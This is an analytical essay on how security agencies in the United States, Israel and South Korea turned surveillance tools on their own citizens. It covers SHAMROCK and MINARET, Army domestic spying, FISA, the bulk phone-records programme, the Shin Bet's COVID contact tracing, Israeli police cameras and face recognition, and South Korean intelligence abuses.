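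SHAMROCK was meant to find the coded telegrams of foreign governments, and at first analysts sorted the copies by hand. The NSA inherited the program in 1952. In the 1960s the telegraph companies switched to magnetic tape, and the NSA copied the tapes and sorted them by computer, which let it pick out telegrams to or from any American whose name was on a list. In the program's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

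SHAMROCK became a tool for watching Americans in the 1960s, apparently without anyone deciding that it should. A new storage format made this practical at about the same time that other agencies were sending lists of names. AI could plausibly have a similar effect on archives that agencies already hold but cannot read. Archives that were harmless in practice could become searchable without new collection or a new law. The comparison is loose because 1960s computers could match words but not interpret them.

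### From travel to Cuba to peace marches

The NSA's watch lists contained names and phrases that analysts looked for in intercepted messages. In the early 1960s the lists covered Americans who travelled to Cuba or did business there, and people who might threaten the president. On 20 October 1967, the day before a large anti-war march on the Pentagon, General William Yarborough, the Army's intelligence chief, asked the NSA for any sign that foreign governments were influencing American "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented.

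About 1,200 American names went on the NSA's watch list between 1967 and 1973. The FBI submitted some 950 of them, the Secret Service about 180, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency about 50 between them. The NSA added 50 to 75. In 1969 the agency codenamed the work MINARET and gave it a charter that extended beyond foreign influence to any American whose activities might cause civil disturbances. Under the charter, staff had to hide the NSA's role. Reports carried no serial numbers and were stamped "For Background Use Only".

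By 1973 the NSA's watch lists had produced about 2,000 reports. The Church Committee found no evidence that foreign powers significantly supported or controlled the protesters, and the FBI official who had supplied names considered the results of little value. The NSA's director, General Lew Allen, said the agency's work had prevented a major terrorist act. Both claims can be true, because the lists covered foreign terrorists and drug traffickers as well as American protesters.

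A separate list shows how easily the police can borrow a foreign intelligence tool. In 1970 the federal drugs bureau suspected that dealers were arranging shipments from public phones in New York. It thought it could not legally tap the phones, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits that carried the calls and gave it the names of 450 Americans. The CIA joined in late 1972 and left after about three months, when its lawyer concluded that the monitoring was law enforcement. The NSA stopped in June 1973 and destroyed its records of the drug work within a few months.

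MINARET ended largely because of a Supreme Court ruling in a case that did not involve the NSA. In June 1972 the Court held in the case, known as *Keith*, that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even in the name of national security. In a criminal case the following year, the government had to say whether it had intercepted the defendants' communications, and it dropped the prosecution rather than reveal the watch list. Justice Department officials, who said they had not known about the lists, learned of them through that prosecution, and in October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA to stop passing on the material. The public learned of MINARET two years later.

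### The Army looks for a foreign hand

The Army's domestic programme, CONUS Intel (short for Continental United States Intelligence), was larger and cruder, with 1,500 agents and 100,000 files. It began because Army commanders, who had sent troops to enforce desegregation in the South and then seen the 1965 riots in Los Angeles, wanted to know what they would face in the next city. The plan was to collect intelligence only when a deployment was likely, but it did not forbid starting earlier, and officers soon argued that continuous surveillance was necessary.

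According to The American Scholar, the theory behind the expansion came from Vietnam. Officers trained in counter-insurgency assumed that riots had a core of organisers whom somebody abroad had trained. After the Detroit riot of 1967, Yarborough told his staff to collect biographies of everyone whose name came up, and he expected to find that they had trained "in Havana or Peking". An Army branch that had previously analysed only foreign intelligence opened a North America desk in 1965, and by 1968 it had more people working on the United States than on Vietnam. An Army report that spring found no hard evidence of a communist conspiracy but still recommended constant observation.

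So agents went to church youth groups, a priests' conference on birth control, and a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington. They spent some 26,000 hours on the Poor People's Campaign of 1968. Yarborough seems to have believed in the foreign threat, so it was probably not just a pretext. But no evidence could shake his belief, so the effect on the people in the files was much the same as if it had been.

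Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, exposed the Army's surveillance programme in a magazine article in January 1970. *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (Baskir, 1974), written by the chief counsel to Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee, describes what followed. The Army sent legislators a long, reassuring letter, and most of them lost interest. It issued restrictions in June 1970, but Ervin thought they had too many exceptions. In December it issued tighter ones, along with a classified modification that changed them in important ways.

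That December, John O'Brien, a former sergeant, alleged that his unit had watched about 800 people in Illinois, including Senator Adlai Stevenson. The Secretary of the Army denied the allegation after a three-day check, but two months later the Army admitted that it had a file on Stevenson.

The hearings of February and March 1971 drew publicity, but Ervin's bill to make such surveillance a crime never passed. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a lawsuit by people the Army had watched, because they could not show that the surveillance had done them specific harm. Baskir's staff heard that senior intelligence officers regarded the scandal as a passing "flap" and expected to resume the surveillance afterwards.

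### What the Church Committee found, and what Congress required

The Church Committee also reported that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973 and had indexed about 300,000 people in a computer system during its own search for foreign influence on protesters. The FBI had investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People for more than 25 years, looking for communist links, although a report in the first year had found that the association tended to avoid communists.

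The committee's main finding was that programmes with limited goals, such as catching spies, consistently expanded to cover lawful political activity. It blamed all three branches of government. Presidents from Roosevelt to Nixon had permitted or encouraged political intelligence, Congress had seldom asked how agencies spent their money, and few cases had reached the courts.

The Church Committee nearly missed SHAMROCK, the NSA's telegram-copying programme. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalls spending weeks investigating the NSA for the committee and hearing of nothing worse than complaints about parking spaces and a few staff cheating on their working hours. The committee got its lead in May 1975, when it received the CIA's list of the CIA's own past abuses, which mentioned a New York office for copying telegrams. The Defense Secretary ended SHAMROCK that month. An NSA official told Snider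 that the inquiry was not the reason and that the programme "just wasn't producing very much of value". The committee published its report in November over President Ford's objections.

The committee warned that no statute prevented the NSA from starting the watch lists again. Congress answered with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Under the Act, the government generally had to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. The application had to meet several conditions:

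- The judge had to find probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. For an American, this generally meant knowingly taking part in spying, sabotage or terrorism on its behalf.
- No American could count as an agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and protest.
- A senior official had to certify that the purpose was foreign intelligence and that ordinary investigation could not reasonably obtain it.
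- The agency had to follow rules for limiting what it kept and shared about Americans.

FISA had exceptions for emergencies, for lines that only foreign governments used, and for the first 15 days after a declaration of war. It would have blocked MINARET's lists of Americans and probably SHAMROCK. But it would have done almost nothing about CONUS Intel, because it regulated electronic surveillance and the Army had mostly sent people to meetings. It also left most interception abroad to the president's rules. Congress never passed the general charter for the NSA that the committee had wanted.

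### Phone records after September 2001

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, without going to the FISA court. In 2006 the government moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, an amendment to FISA that let the court order a company to hand over records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court secretly accepted the government's argument that all the records were relevant because the government could only find the useful ones by searching the whole collection.

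An analyst searching this metadata began with a number suspected of a link to terrorism and could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, the third step alone would reach 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers. The method suited a search for an unknown accomplice, but nearly everyone it reached would be innocent.

Newspapers reported parts of the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2006, but the government did not confirm the programme until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order in June 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. That month President Obama limited searches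 to numbers within two steps of a starting number and required a court to approve each starting number. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorised bulk collection.

Congress might still have done nothing if a sunset clause had not ended Section 215 on 1 June 2015. The next day it passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to request those linked to a specific, court-approved search term. Bulk collection ended that November. Under the narrower programme, the NSA still received more than 500 million call records in 2017 from orders covering about 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted all the records it had received since 2015, because companies had sent some it had no right to hold. It stopped using the programme in early 2019, and the legal power expired in March 2020 when Congress failed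 to renew it.

The table shows the time from the start of each domestic use to its exposure. The last column marks cases where officials acted before the public knew.

| Programme | Scale | Legal basis | How it came to light | Start to exposure | Exposure to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military intelligence at home, from 1917 | 282 officers and 1,159 civilians by the war's end, not all on domestic work | No statute; wartime orders | Officer's letter to sheriffs, 1922 | About 5 years | Months |
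| Census records, 1941–47 | Tables used in removing about 120,000 people; 79 names known | Existing rules for tables; Second War Powers Act for names | Historical research, 2000 and 2007 | About 58 years for small-area tables, 64 for names | Power lapsed in 1947, before exposure |
| SHAMROCK, 1945–75 | Millions of telegrams | Private assurances from officials | Senate inquiry and press, 1975 | 30 years | Ended 3 months before the press reports; FISA 3 years after |
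| MINARET, 1967–73 | About 1,200 American names | Secret executive directives | Senate inquiry and press, 1975 | 8 years | Ended 2 years before exposure; FISA 3 years after |
| CONUS Intel, 1965–71 | 1,500 agents, 100,000 files | Army's civil disturbance role; no statute | Former captain's article, 1970 | 5 years | 5 months to the first order |
| Bulk phone records, 2001–15 | Records from major phone companies | Presidential order, then Section 215 from 2006 | Snowden's leak, 2013 | Nearly 12 years | 2 years |

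### Do emergency powers ever go away?

The economist Robert Higgs set out the best-known version of the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). As Coyne and Hall summarise it, a crisis brings demands for action and government grows, then shrinks somewhat, but often stays larger and more active than before. Higgs argues that officials rarely give back all the power they gained, because a crisis leaves behind new agencies, legal precedents and changed beliefs about what government may do. His evidence is mostly economic, such as taxes and wartime controls on industry.

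The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that governments often withdraw emergency powers. Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, ended soon after the Civil War. They also asked why people who accepted a power because of a danger could not reject it once the danger passed. If a power does survive, voters may have found it useful.

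All six American programmes in the table ended, so on that narrow question the record supports Posner and Vermeule. The census case is their strongest evidence, because the legal power lapsed after the war, the confidentiality rules returned, and the government eventually paid compensation. FISA also supports them, because it left Americans with more legal protection from intelligence agencies in 1978 than they had before the Vietnam War, which is hard to explain with the ratchet theory.

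SHAMROCK is the strongest evidence for Higgs's argument. It began after the war that justified it had ended, and it lasted three decades because the Cold War was a new reason to continue it and hardly anyone was checking. The First World War offers evidence for both sides of the argument. The Army cut back its domestic surveillance after 1922, but it kept its links with people who knew how to do the work and resumed it on a larger scale in the Second World War.

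Until 2001, the Vietnam-era programmes seem to support Posner and Vermeule. The Army had stopped watching protesters on its own orders, but Congress passed no statute against the practice. That left the Army free to resume, as some of its officers had expected, and surveillance rose again with the next threat instead of growing continuously. The American Scholar reports that a Pentagon counter-intelligence unit kept a database of possible threats to military sites at home, which soon included files on Quaker meetings and anti-war protests.

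The phone-records programme is the hardest case to judge. The legal power expired while terrorism was still a threat, which is strong evidence against the view that wartime powers never recede. But Just Security argues that agencies now buy bulk data about Americans on a far greater scale than Section 215 ever allowed. If so, the government gave up the legal power but kept much of its ability to collect Americans' data. FISA's record after 2001 is equally discouraging. The court that Congress created to restrain surveillance approved bulk collection for nine years, and later legislation loosened the Act's rules for foreign targets through a power known as Section 702.

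On balance, Higgs seems right about organisations and know-how, and Posner and Vermeule seem right about specific legal powers. But the table probably makes Posner and Vermeule's case look stronger than it is, because it cannot include programmes that are still running in secret.

The surveillance rarely ended because the threat had passed. Of the six, only the census power clearly did. The others stopped when a letter or article embarrassed the Army, when a court ruling made a secret hard to keep, or when a sunset clause forced a vote. Poor results also contributed. Officials admitted that SHAMROCK produced little, and the later phone-records programme cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 for very little new information. Weak programmes were easier to abandon when they cost a lot to run. If AI makes reading and sorting nearly free, agencies will have less reason to shut down programmes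 that find nothing, and more of them may keep running as SHAMROCK did.

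## How far has Israel turned counter-terrorism technology on its own citizens?

Israel has faced hostile armies, missiles or terrorist attacks for most of its existence, so if external threats lead democracies to use security technology on their own citizens, the effect should be easy to see there. One case clearly shows it. For about 11 months during the COVID-19 pandemic, the state used the Tool, its counter-terrorism phone database, to trace the contacts of ordinary patients. The rest of the record is more mixed. Police have built a large camera network, partly without legal authority, but the Knesset, Israel's parliament, appears to have passed none of the bills that would let them use face recognition in public places.

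### Three populations

The Shin Bet is a domestic agency that usually watches Palestinian and Israeli extremists, according to Michigan Public, and it answers only to the prime minister. Israel could therefore use the agency's existing counter-terrorism tools on more people, whereas the United States brought in the NSA, a foreign intelligence agency, for domestic work.

How much surveillance someone faces depends heavily on which population they belong to. Roughly three million Palestinians live in the West Bank, which the Israeli army has controlled since 1967. They are not Israeli citizens and cannot vote for the government that commands the army. Surveillance there resembles the foreign testing ground in Coyne and Hall's account of the boomerang effect, and is not domestic use in the ordinary sense.

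Palestinian citizens of Israel, about a fifth of all citizens, can vote and have the same formal right to privacy as anyone else, but ministers often justify new police technology by pointing to crime in these citizens' towns. The state rarely treats Jewish citizens, who are the majority, as a collective security threat. Israel annexed East Jerusalem and polices it as part of the country, but most Palestinians there are permanent residents, not citizens.

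### What the Tool holds

The legal basis for the Tool is Section 11 of the Shin Bet's 2002 statute, which lets the prime minister order phone and internet companies to hand over any data except the content of conversations. The section was added to the bill late and attracted little attention. Avi Dichter, who then ran the service, later said, "we tried to pass it under the radar screen", according to about:intel, a website on surveillance policy.

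Israel's telecom companies continuously send the Shin Bet location, call and browsing records, including which antenna each phone is using. The head of the service authorises searches for up to six months and can renew them indefinitely. No judge approves them first, although police need a court's permission for some phone records. The rules on how long the service keeps the data are secret.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Out of Flight Mode* reports that senior Shin Bet officials have said the records mean nothing until someone looks at them. That is less reassuring as AI makes the records easier to examine, although as far as outsiders know, the Tool itself only matches records and does not interpret them.

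The Israel Democracy Institute reports that the Shin Bet also occasionally let the police use the Tool's data outside the pandemic, though it turned down several other agencies that wanted access. These searches received far less attention than contact tracing, but they may matter more for civil liberties because the police, unlike the Health Ministry, can arrest people.

### Tracing patients before there was a law

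Confirmed COVID-19 infections in Israel rose from half a dozen to 178 within a fortnight in March 2020, according to Cahane's *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (2021). Around 8 March, the Shin Bet began tracing contacts with the Tool, a counter-terrorism technology. The State Comptroller, the government's auditor, later determined that these first searches had no legal basis. The government issued emergency regulations about a week after the searches began, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*.

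The tracing worked in four steps:

1. The Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet a patient's name, identity number and phone number.
2. The service looked up where the phone had been during the previous 14 days.
3. It searched for other phones that had come within two metres of it for at least 15 minutes.
4. It sent the ministry the patient's route, the contacts' identities, and the time and place of each contact, and the ministry texted the contacts.

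The search covered basic phones as well as smartphones. This mattered to the government because about half a million ultra-Orthodox Israelis do not own smartphones, so could not use a tracing app. Officials also argued that patients forget where they have been and cannot name the strangers who sat near them on a bus.

A second set of regulations let the police obtain location samples from phone companies to check that people were staying in quarantine. The government drafted a law to replace them but dropped it in April after several debates in a Knesset committee. The regulations lapsed, while the Shin Bet's role continued past the first wave.

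### Half a million contacts

The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* gives unusually detailed figures for a secret system. By 3 August 2020, the Health Ministry had sent the Shin Bet the details of 62,219 patients. The service identified 499,577 contacts of 43,250 of these patients, or between 11 and 12 per patient. Only 17,719 of the contacts, about 3.5%, turned out to be infected.

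Any kind of tracing will catch some people who were exposed but not infected, so a contact who stays healthy was not necessarily flagged by mistake. The fair comparison is with interviews, in which investigators asked patients whom they had met. About 24% of the contacts found through interviews were infected, so interviewers sent about four people into quarantine for each infected person they found, compared with about 28 for the Tool.

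One reason for the gap is that the Tool could not locate people precisely enough. The Shin Bet could not provide locations at the resolution the task required, according to Israel National News's report on the audit. A system designed to show that a suspect visited a certain neighbourhood may not be able to tell whether two people shared a table or were on opposite sides of a wall.

The 3.5% figure probably makes the Tool look worse than it was. Only 20.7% of people who received a quarantine text had taken a test, according to Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkowitz (2020), so the count missed some infections. The service also said its rate had risen to 4.6% by September, and the Health Ministry put it at 7.3% after adjusting for relatives and duplicates.

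The Tool's advantage was volume. Israel Hayom (2020) reported from the comptroller's findings that phone tracing had identified 394,701 exposed people, while the ministry's investigators had identified 132,762. Multiplying each total by its success rate gives about 14,000 infected contacts found by phone tracing and 32,000 found by interviews. If the ministry's 7.3% success rate for phone tracing is used instead, the phone total rises to about 29,000. The calculation is rough because the figures may not cover exactly the same dates, but it suggests that the interviews found at least as many infected people while sending far fewer people into quarantine.

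The best argument for the Tool is that it found people whom the interviews could not, such as strangers who had shared a bus with a patient. The Shin Bet estimated that the Tool located 40% to 60% of infected people who were not relatives of a known patient.

The work also disrupted one department's normal activity and exposed some of the Shin Bet's methods. The comptroller found four incidents in which staff broke the rules in ways that could have affected privacy, although the service had kept the data on separate servers and limited access to a few dozen people. These problems help explain why Nadav Argaman, then head of the Shin Bet, did not want the job. An agency that depends on secrecy has its own reasons to avoid a public role, so his reluctance was not necessarily about privacy.

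### What the judges allowed

Several petitioners went to the Supreme Court within days of the first regulations. They included a civil rights association; Adalah, which defends the rights of the Arab minority; and the Joint List, an alliance of mostly Arab parties. On 19 March 2020 the court gave the newly elected Knesset, which had no working committees, until noon on 24 March to set up oversight, or the tracing would have to stop. The Knesset set up the committees on the day of the deadline.

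The government then based the tracing on a clause of the Shin Bet's statute that lets it give the service extra tasks to protect "essential national security interests". In its *Ben Meir* ruling of 26 April, the court held that this clause covers civilian matters only when there is a severe and imminent danger. It found that the epidemic had met that test in March, when there was no time to pass a law. But urgency weakens over time, so the government would need a statute to continue the tracing after the end of April.

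The court also decided, by two votes to one, that the Shin Bet could trace an infected journalist only with the journalist's consent, because the search might expose confidential sources. Justice Hanan Melcer wanted any future law to bar the use of the data in criminal investigations.

*Ben Meir* directly counters the ratchet, because it makes an emergency power harder to justify each time the government extends it. Chachko (2020), in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*, found it remarkable that judges would halt a major safety programme in the middle of an emergency. about:intel is more critical, noting that the court never struck down any authorisation to use the Tool. Both are right, because the judges forced the government to ask the Knesset, and in July 2020 the Knesset agreed despite Argaman's objections. The new law allowed tracing only when there were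 more than 200 new cases a day, and it had a sunset clause.

On 1 March 2021, Israel's High Court ruled that from 14 March the Shin Bet could use its phone-tracking tool only on coronavirus patients who refused to cooperate with an interview. Six of the seven judges formed the majority, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, by Israel's Mission in Geneva. The seventh, Justice Anat Baron, wanted the tracing to stop immediately, according to the New Israel Fund's *Victory Against Unlawful State Surveillance*. Justice Isaac Amit wrote that a secretive method in the hands of a security service forms "an acidic compound that can corrode the iron defenses of any democracy".

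The High Court ruling was a smaller defeat for the government than it sounds. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance* reported that ministers had promised the same limit in December, when the service's share of the tracing had already fallen to about 10%. The court held the government to that promise at a time when contact-tracing interviews were working better and vaccination was well under way.

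The law expired in July 2021. When the omicron variant appeared that November, the government brought the tracing back within days under new emergency regulations. It had rehearsed this a few weeks earlier. The regulations lasted five days and applied only to people with the new variant. The court upheld them on their last day, relying partly on classified data that the petitioners could not see. The government decided that evening not to continue the tracing, apparently because Knesset members from both sides opposed a new law.

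The legislature ended the tracing, but the Tool still collects everyone's records. In May 2022 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the court to review the Tool's ordinary use in counter-terrorism, which none of the pandemic cases had challenged.

### Police spyware and number plates

In 2022 an Israeli newspaper claimed that the police had used spyware from NSO Group, an Israeli company. Spyware is more intrusive than the Tool because it can read the content of a phone.

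*Use of Technological Tools for Enforcement Purposes*, published by the State Comptroller of Israel in January 2026, examined wiretapping devices and tools that police install on a target's own device, which can reach both stored and live information (Pearl Cohen, *Israel Comptroller Uncovers Failures in Police Use of Surveillance Technology*). It found that police had carried out prohibited installations, collected data they were not allowed to have, and used the results. This confirms that police exceeded their powers, but it is a separate matter from the press claims about particular targets.

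The comptroller blamed much of this on the lack of a statute covering such tools, and found that the gap had also kept the police from using them effectively against serious crime.

Powerful people may also have been targets. In August 2023 the Justice Ministry began an inquiry into the use of spyware to gather illegal evidence in prominent cases, including Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's corruption trial, according to JNS's *Israeli government backs bill to use facial recognition tech*. Politicians have a reason to restrain the police if they fear their own phones will be hacked, but they may lack that reason when the targets are an unpopular minority.

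Israeli police were using Hawk-Eye, their number-plate system, before a law authorising it took effect on 8 January 2024. Its cameras photograph the people inside cars as well as the plates. The public learned of it from a press investigation in about 2020, when neither the courts nor the Knesset oversaw it. According to JNS's *Israeli government backs police use of facial recognition cameras*, the system can flag cars whose owners' driving licences have expired as well as stolen cars.

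A Knesset (2024) committee approved the detailed rules that September by three votes to one. Gilad Kariv, who voted against them, complained that the drafters had rejected many comments from Israel's privacy regulator. Merav Ben Ari, an opposition member who spoke in favour, noted that the law had been drafted during the previous Knesset. The war therefore does not explain why the government wanted the law, although it may have made the law easier to pass.

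City governments have similarly used their own number-plate cameras to issue hundreds of millions of shekels in fines without legal authority, according to Edri-Hulata (2026), in *Israeli Court Rules Against Use of 'Smart Cameras' to Enforce Parking Violations*. Parking enforcement is not a response to an external threat, which suggests that some of Israel's habit of installing systems before there is a law to authorise them is unrelated to such threats.

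### Faces in the West Bank and in Israel

The army's use of face recognition on Palestinians is more advanced than anything the police are known to use on Israeli citizens. In 2023 Amnesty International reported that the Red Wolf system scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints in Hebron, in the West Bank, and adds people it does not recognise to its database. It also reported that cameras in East Jerusalem's Old City can recognise faces. Israel regards East Jerusalem as its own territory, so by its own definition those cameras are a domestic use of the technology.

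In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that the army had put 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians on Amazon's cloud to use the company's face recognition software, Rekognition, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026). The West Bank has about that many Palestinian residents, though some people may appear in more than one photograph. Rekognition is a commercial product, so this is also a case of a military acquiring civilian AI.

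Inside Israel, the police now have the hardware for a similar system. In *Revealed*, Blau and Dolev (2026) used court documents to show that 6,641 cameras were connected to a police network by the end of 2024, and that police planned to add about 5,000 more. The police had merged 26 networks into one. About 2,500 of the cameras are in Jerusalem, which has roughly a tenth of Israel's population.

The police asked for equipment that included cameras designed for face recognition, which had to handle at least 30 people in an image and support lists of people to flag or ignore. No law allows the police to use these functions. Gil Gan-Mor, a civil rights lawyer quoted by Blau and Dolev, thinks the police expect to get the authority later and are buying the cameras in advance. The documents do not show that police have turned the functions on.

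Governments have been trying to authorise face recognition since 2013. The more recent attempts are:

| Date | Sponsor | What it would allow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Draft bill with police support | Matching faces from a national camera network against police records | Did not become law |
| 2022 | Naftali Bennett's government | Identifying people in real time and sharing data with the Shin Bet and military intelligence | Ministers approved it, but it did not become law |
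| September 2023 | Itamar Ben-Gvir and Yariv Levin, ministers in Netanyahu's government | Use against serious crime, with a ban at protests and deletion of most data within 72 hours | Ministers approved it, but the January 2024 law left out face recognition |
| March 2025 | Zvika Fogel, member of the Knesset | Use against serious crime and threats to state security, and to find missing people | No known progress after it was tabled |
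| May 2025 | Keti Shitrit, member of the Knesset | Use at sports grounds for two years | No known progress after it was tabled |

The reasons given for letting Israeli police use face biometrics from public CCTV have changed more than the proposals themselves. In 2022 Justice Minister Gideon Saar defended the bill as a way of "reining in terror", as Biometric Update's *Draft bill allows Israeli police access to face biometrics from public CCTV* reported. In 2023 ministers emphasised murders in Arab towns, and one 2025 version was about violence at football grounds. According to its explanatory notes, Fogel's bill (Knesset, 2025) took its text from the 2022 bill, which predates the attacks of 7 October 2023. Police seem to have wanted this technology regardless of the security threat, as police in much safer countries do.

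Fogel's bill would limit the first approval for each camera to three months, and the total to a year. After that, an authorised officer could extend it by three months at a time, apparently without limit. The police would report how many people the system identified, but the areas where the cameras stood would be secret.

There is little evidence that the army's own software has moved from Hebron to Israeli cities. Data is more likely to move. JNS points out that for real-time identification to work well, police would need access to face databases held by other bodies, including the army and the Shin Bet. If they got it, a collection built to control people who cannot vote in Israeli elections would help police identify Israeli citizens. The 2022 bill would also have let military intelligence receive data from street cameras in Israel.

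### What the wars changed

On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. A month later, the government proposed a temporary law on sharing data to identify bodies and find missing or captured people. By the end of the year, the Knesset had given the security forces wider access to the national biometric database, according to Biometric Update's *Israel to collect biometrics of visiting foreign nationals*. Identifying the dead is a very good reason to grant access, but that access could remain open for other purposes.

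Another wartime law, a clearer case of the army acting at home, lets the army and the Shin Bet enter the computer systems of private security cameras without the owners' consent. The concern is that enemies could exploit the footage, and The Times of Israel reported that this argument was strengthened when Iranian hackers broke into former prime minister Bennett's Telegram account. A critic quoted there called the law the first to let the army operate within civilian property.

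The external threat seems to be a real cause of the law, which grew out of the war and serves to deny information to the enemy. But the Knesset's defence committee was already discussing a third amendment in December 2024, and legislators later extended the law despite a ceasefire in Gaza. One extension passed its first reading without opposition, according to Ynet's *Approved in first reading*. Gibler's theory predicts this lack of opposition in a country whose territory is under threat.

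After the attack, police also decided to connect the security cameras at all their buildings, because they had been unable to view those at their Sderot station remotely when gunmen attacked it. The tender for that work revealed the face-recognition cameras.

Even after the worst attack in Israel's history, the police did not get the face recognition powers they had sought for a decade. The Knesset passed the January 2024 camera law three months later, during the war, but left out face recognition.

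The war with Iran that began in February 2026 raised the external threat again, but there is little public evidence that it directly changed what agencies do at home. The main dispute that year was about crime. In July, *Haaretz* reported that David Zini, the new head of the Shin Bet, wanted unlimited access to the face database for airports and border crossings, to identify suspects at crime scenes. By law, only the immigration authority may use the database, and it must delete the photographs within 90 days (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026). The attorney general objected that the request would require a change in the law (Haberler, 2026).

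This would move a civilian dataset to a security agency, much as American census tables went to the Army in 1942. It also shows that an agency's own reluctance is a fragile safeguard, since Argaman had resisted a civilian task and six years later Zini was asking for one.

Courts also kept ruling against the police during the war. In September 2026, a Tel Aviv court found that the police had no legal basis for watching people through city cameras, which they had done since 2023 under agreements with local governments, according to IsraelInfo (2026).

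### Do the tools save lives?

The police's argument is strongest on murder. In roughly the first nine months of 2023, violent crime killed 180 Arab citizens, up from 80 in the same period of 2022. The police commissioner, Kobi Shabtai, called that year's face recognition bill "life-saving". Better policing would mostly protect Palestinian citizens, so refusing the police a useful tool would also harm those citizens.

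They would also bear most of the surveillance. Campaigners expected police to put the cameras mainly in Palestinian towns, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel's facial recognition bill risks further abuse of Palestinian rights, campaigners warn*. Pnina Tamano-Shata, the only minister on the committee to oppose the 2022 bill, warned that it would lead to "excessive enforcement of particular populations". The killings more than doubled while the police already had Hawk-Eye. There might have been even more murders without the cameras, but the increase weakens the case for adding thousands more.

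Being able to see inside a police station under attack would plainly help to save lives. This benefit can end up being used to argue for cameras that recognise passers-by, which are not needed for that purpose.

During the pandemic, the government's lawyers argued that saving a single life was enough to justify using the Tool. The judges rejected this argument in March 2021, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *ISA Contact Tracing*. They were right to, because that test would justify almost any surveillance and does not count the lives that the same staff and money might have saved elsewhere. The Jerusalem Post's *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens* reported that the tracing had drawn Shin Bet staff away from counter-terrorism, which also saves lives.

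Outsiders can judge how well the contact tracing worked only because the comptroller published how many people the Tool flagged and how many of them were infected. The Tool's record against terrorism is secret, so it may be much better or much worse. The police do not seem to have published comparable results for their cameras, and in 2023 they refused to tell the Knesset even how many cameras they had, arguing that ambiguity helps deterrence.

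## Why did South Korea's security agencies turn inward, and what has restrained them?

South Korea has faced a hostile army at its border for more than 70 years. The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice and no peace treaty. North Korea has nuclear weapons, over a million soldiers, and artillery that can reach Seoul. The external threat is severe, regardless of how the government describes it.

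Israel found a second use for a counter-terrorism database, while the clearest South Korean cases concern agencies rather than data. Organisations set up to fight North Korea spied on bereaved parents and tried to influence voters, and in December 2024 some of them joined an attempt to shut down parliament.

### The enemy's supposed friends

In October 1948, two months after the founding of the South Korean state, soldiers in the port of Yeosu mutinied rather than suppress a left-wing uprising on the island of Jeju. Parliament passed the National Security Act that December. The Act bans "anti-state" organisations, which mainly means North Korea, and Article 7 allows up to seven years in prison for people who praise or support them. The Act therefore treats some opinions held by South Koreans as part of the threat from North Korea. Since 1991 prosecutors have had to show that the accused knew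 they were endangering the state or its democratic order. The Constitutional Court upheld Article 7 again in 2023.

The fear of infiltrators had a real basis. In January 1968 North Korean commandos got within a few hundred metres of the president's residence before police stopped them. North Korea has also recruited South Koreans as agents, so a "fifth column" accusation rarely sounds absurd and can be hard to disprove.

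General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in May 1961 and founded the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) a few weeks later. It combined foreign intelligence, domestic intelligence and criminal investigation, a combination most democracies try to avoid. In 1975 the government hanged eight men the morning after the Supreme Court upheld their death sentences for plotting on North Korea's behalf. The KCIA had tortured suspects in the case, and a court acquitted all eight men in 2007.

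South Korea was a dictatorship for most of this period, so the KCIA's early record provides little evidence about how democracies behave. The years since 1987, when mass protests forced the government to accept free presidential elections, are a better test.

### What continued after 1987

The KCIA became the Agency for National Security Planning in 1981 and the National Intelligence Service (NIS) in 1999. In 2005 the NIS admitted that it and its predecessor had illegally tapped mobile phones until 2002. Before the 2012 presidential election, NIS officers posted online comments that favoured the ruling party's candidate. The agency's director, Won Sei-hoon, later went to prison for this. The military's Cyber Command, created in 2010 largely to counter North Korean hackers, ran a similar campaign. Officials defended the comments as psychological warfare against the North.

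Parliament responded in December 2020 with a law that ended the NIS's role in collecting domestic political intelligence and transferred its power to investigate National Security Act crimes to the police, effective January 2024.

Military counter-intelligence had a separate history and kept changing its name:

| Period | Name | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1991 | Military Security Command | Exposure of its files on civilians |
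| 1991–2018 | Defense Security Command | Surveillance of ferry victims' families and a martial-law plan |
| 2018–2022 | Defense Security Support Command | A new government changed the name |
| 2022–2026 | Defense Counterintelligence Command | Its part in the 2024 martial law |

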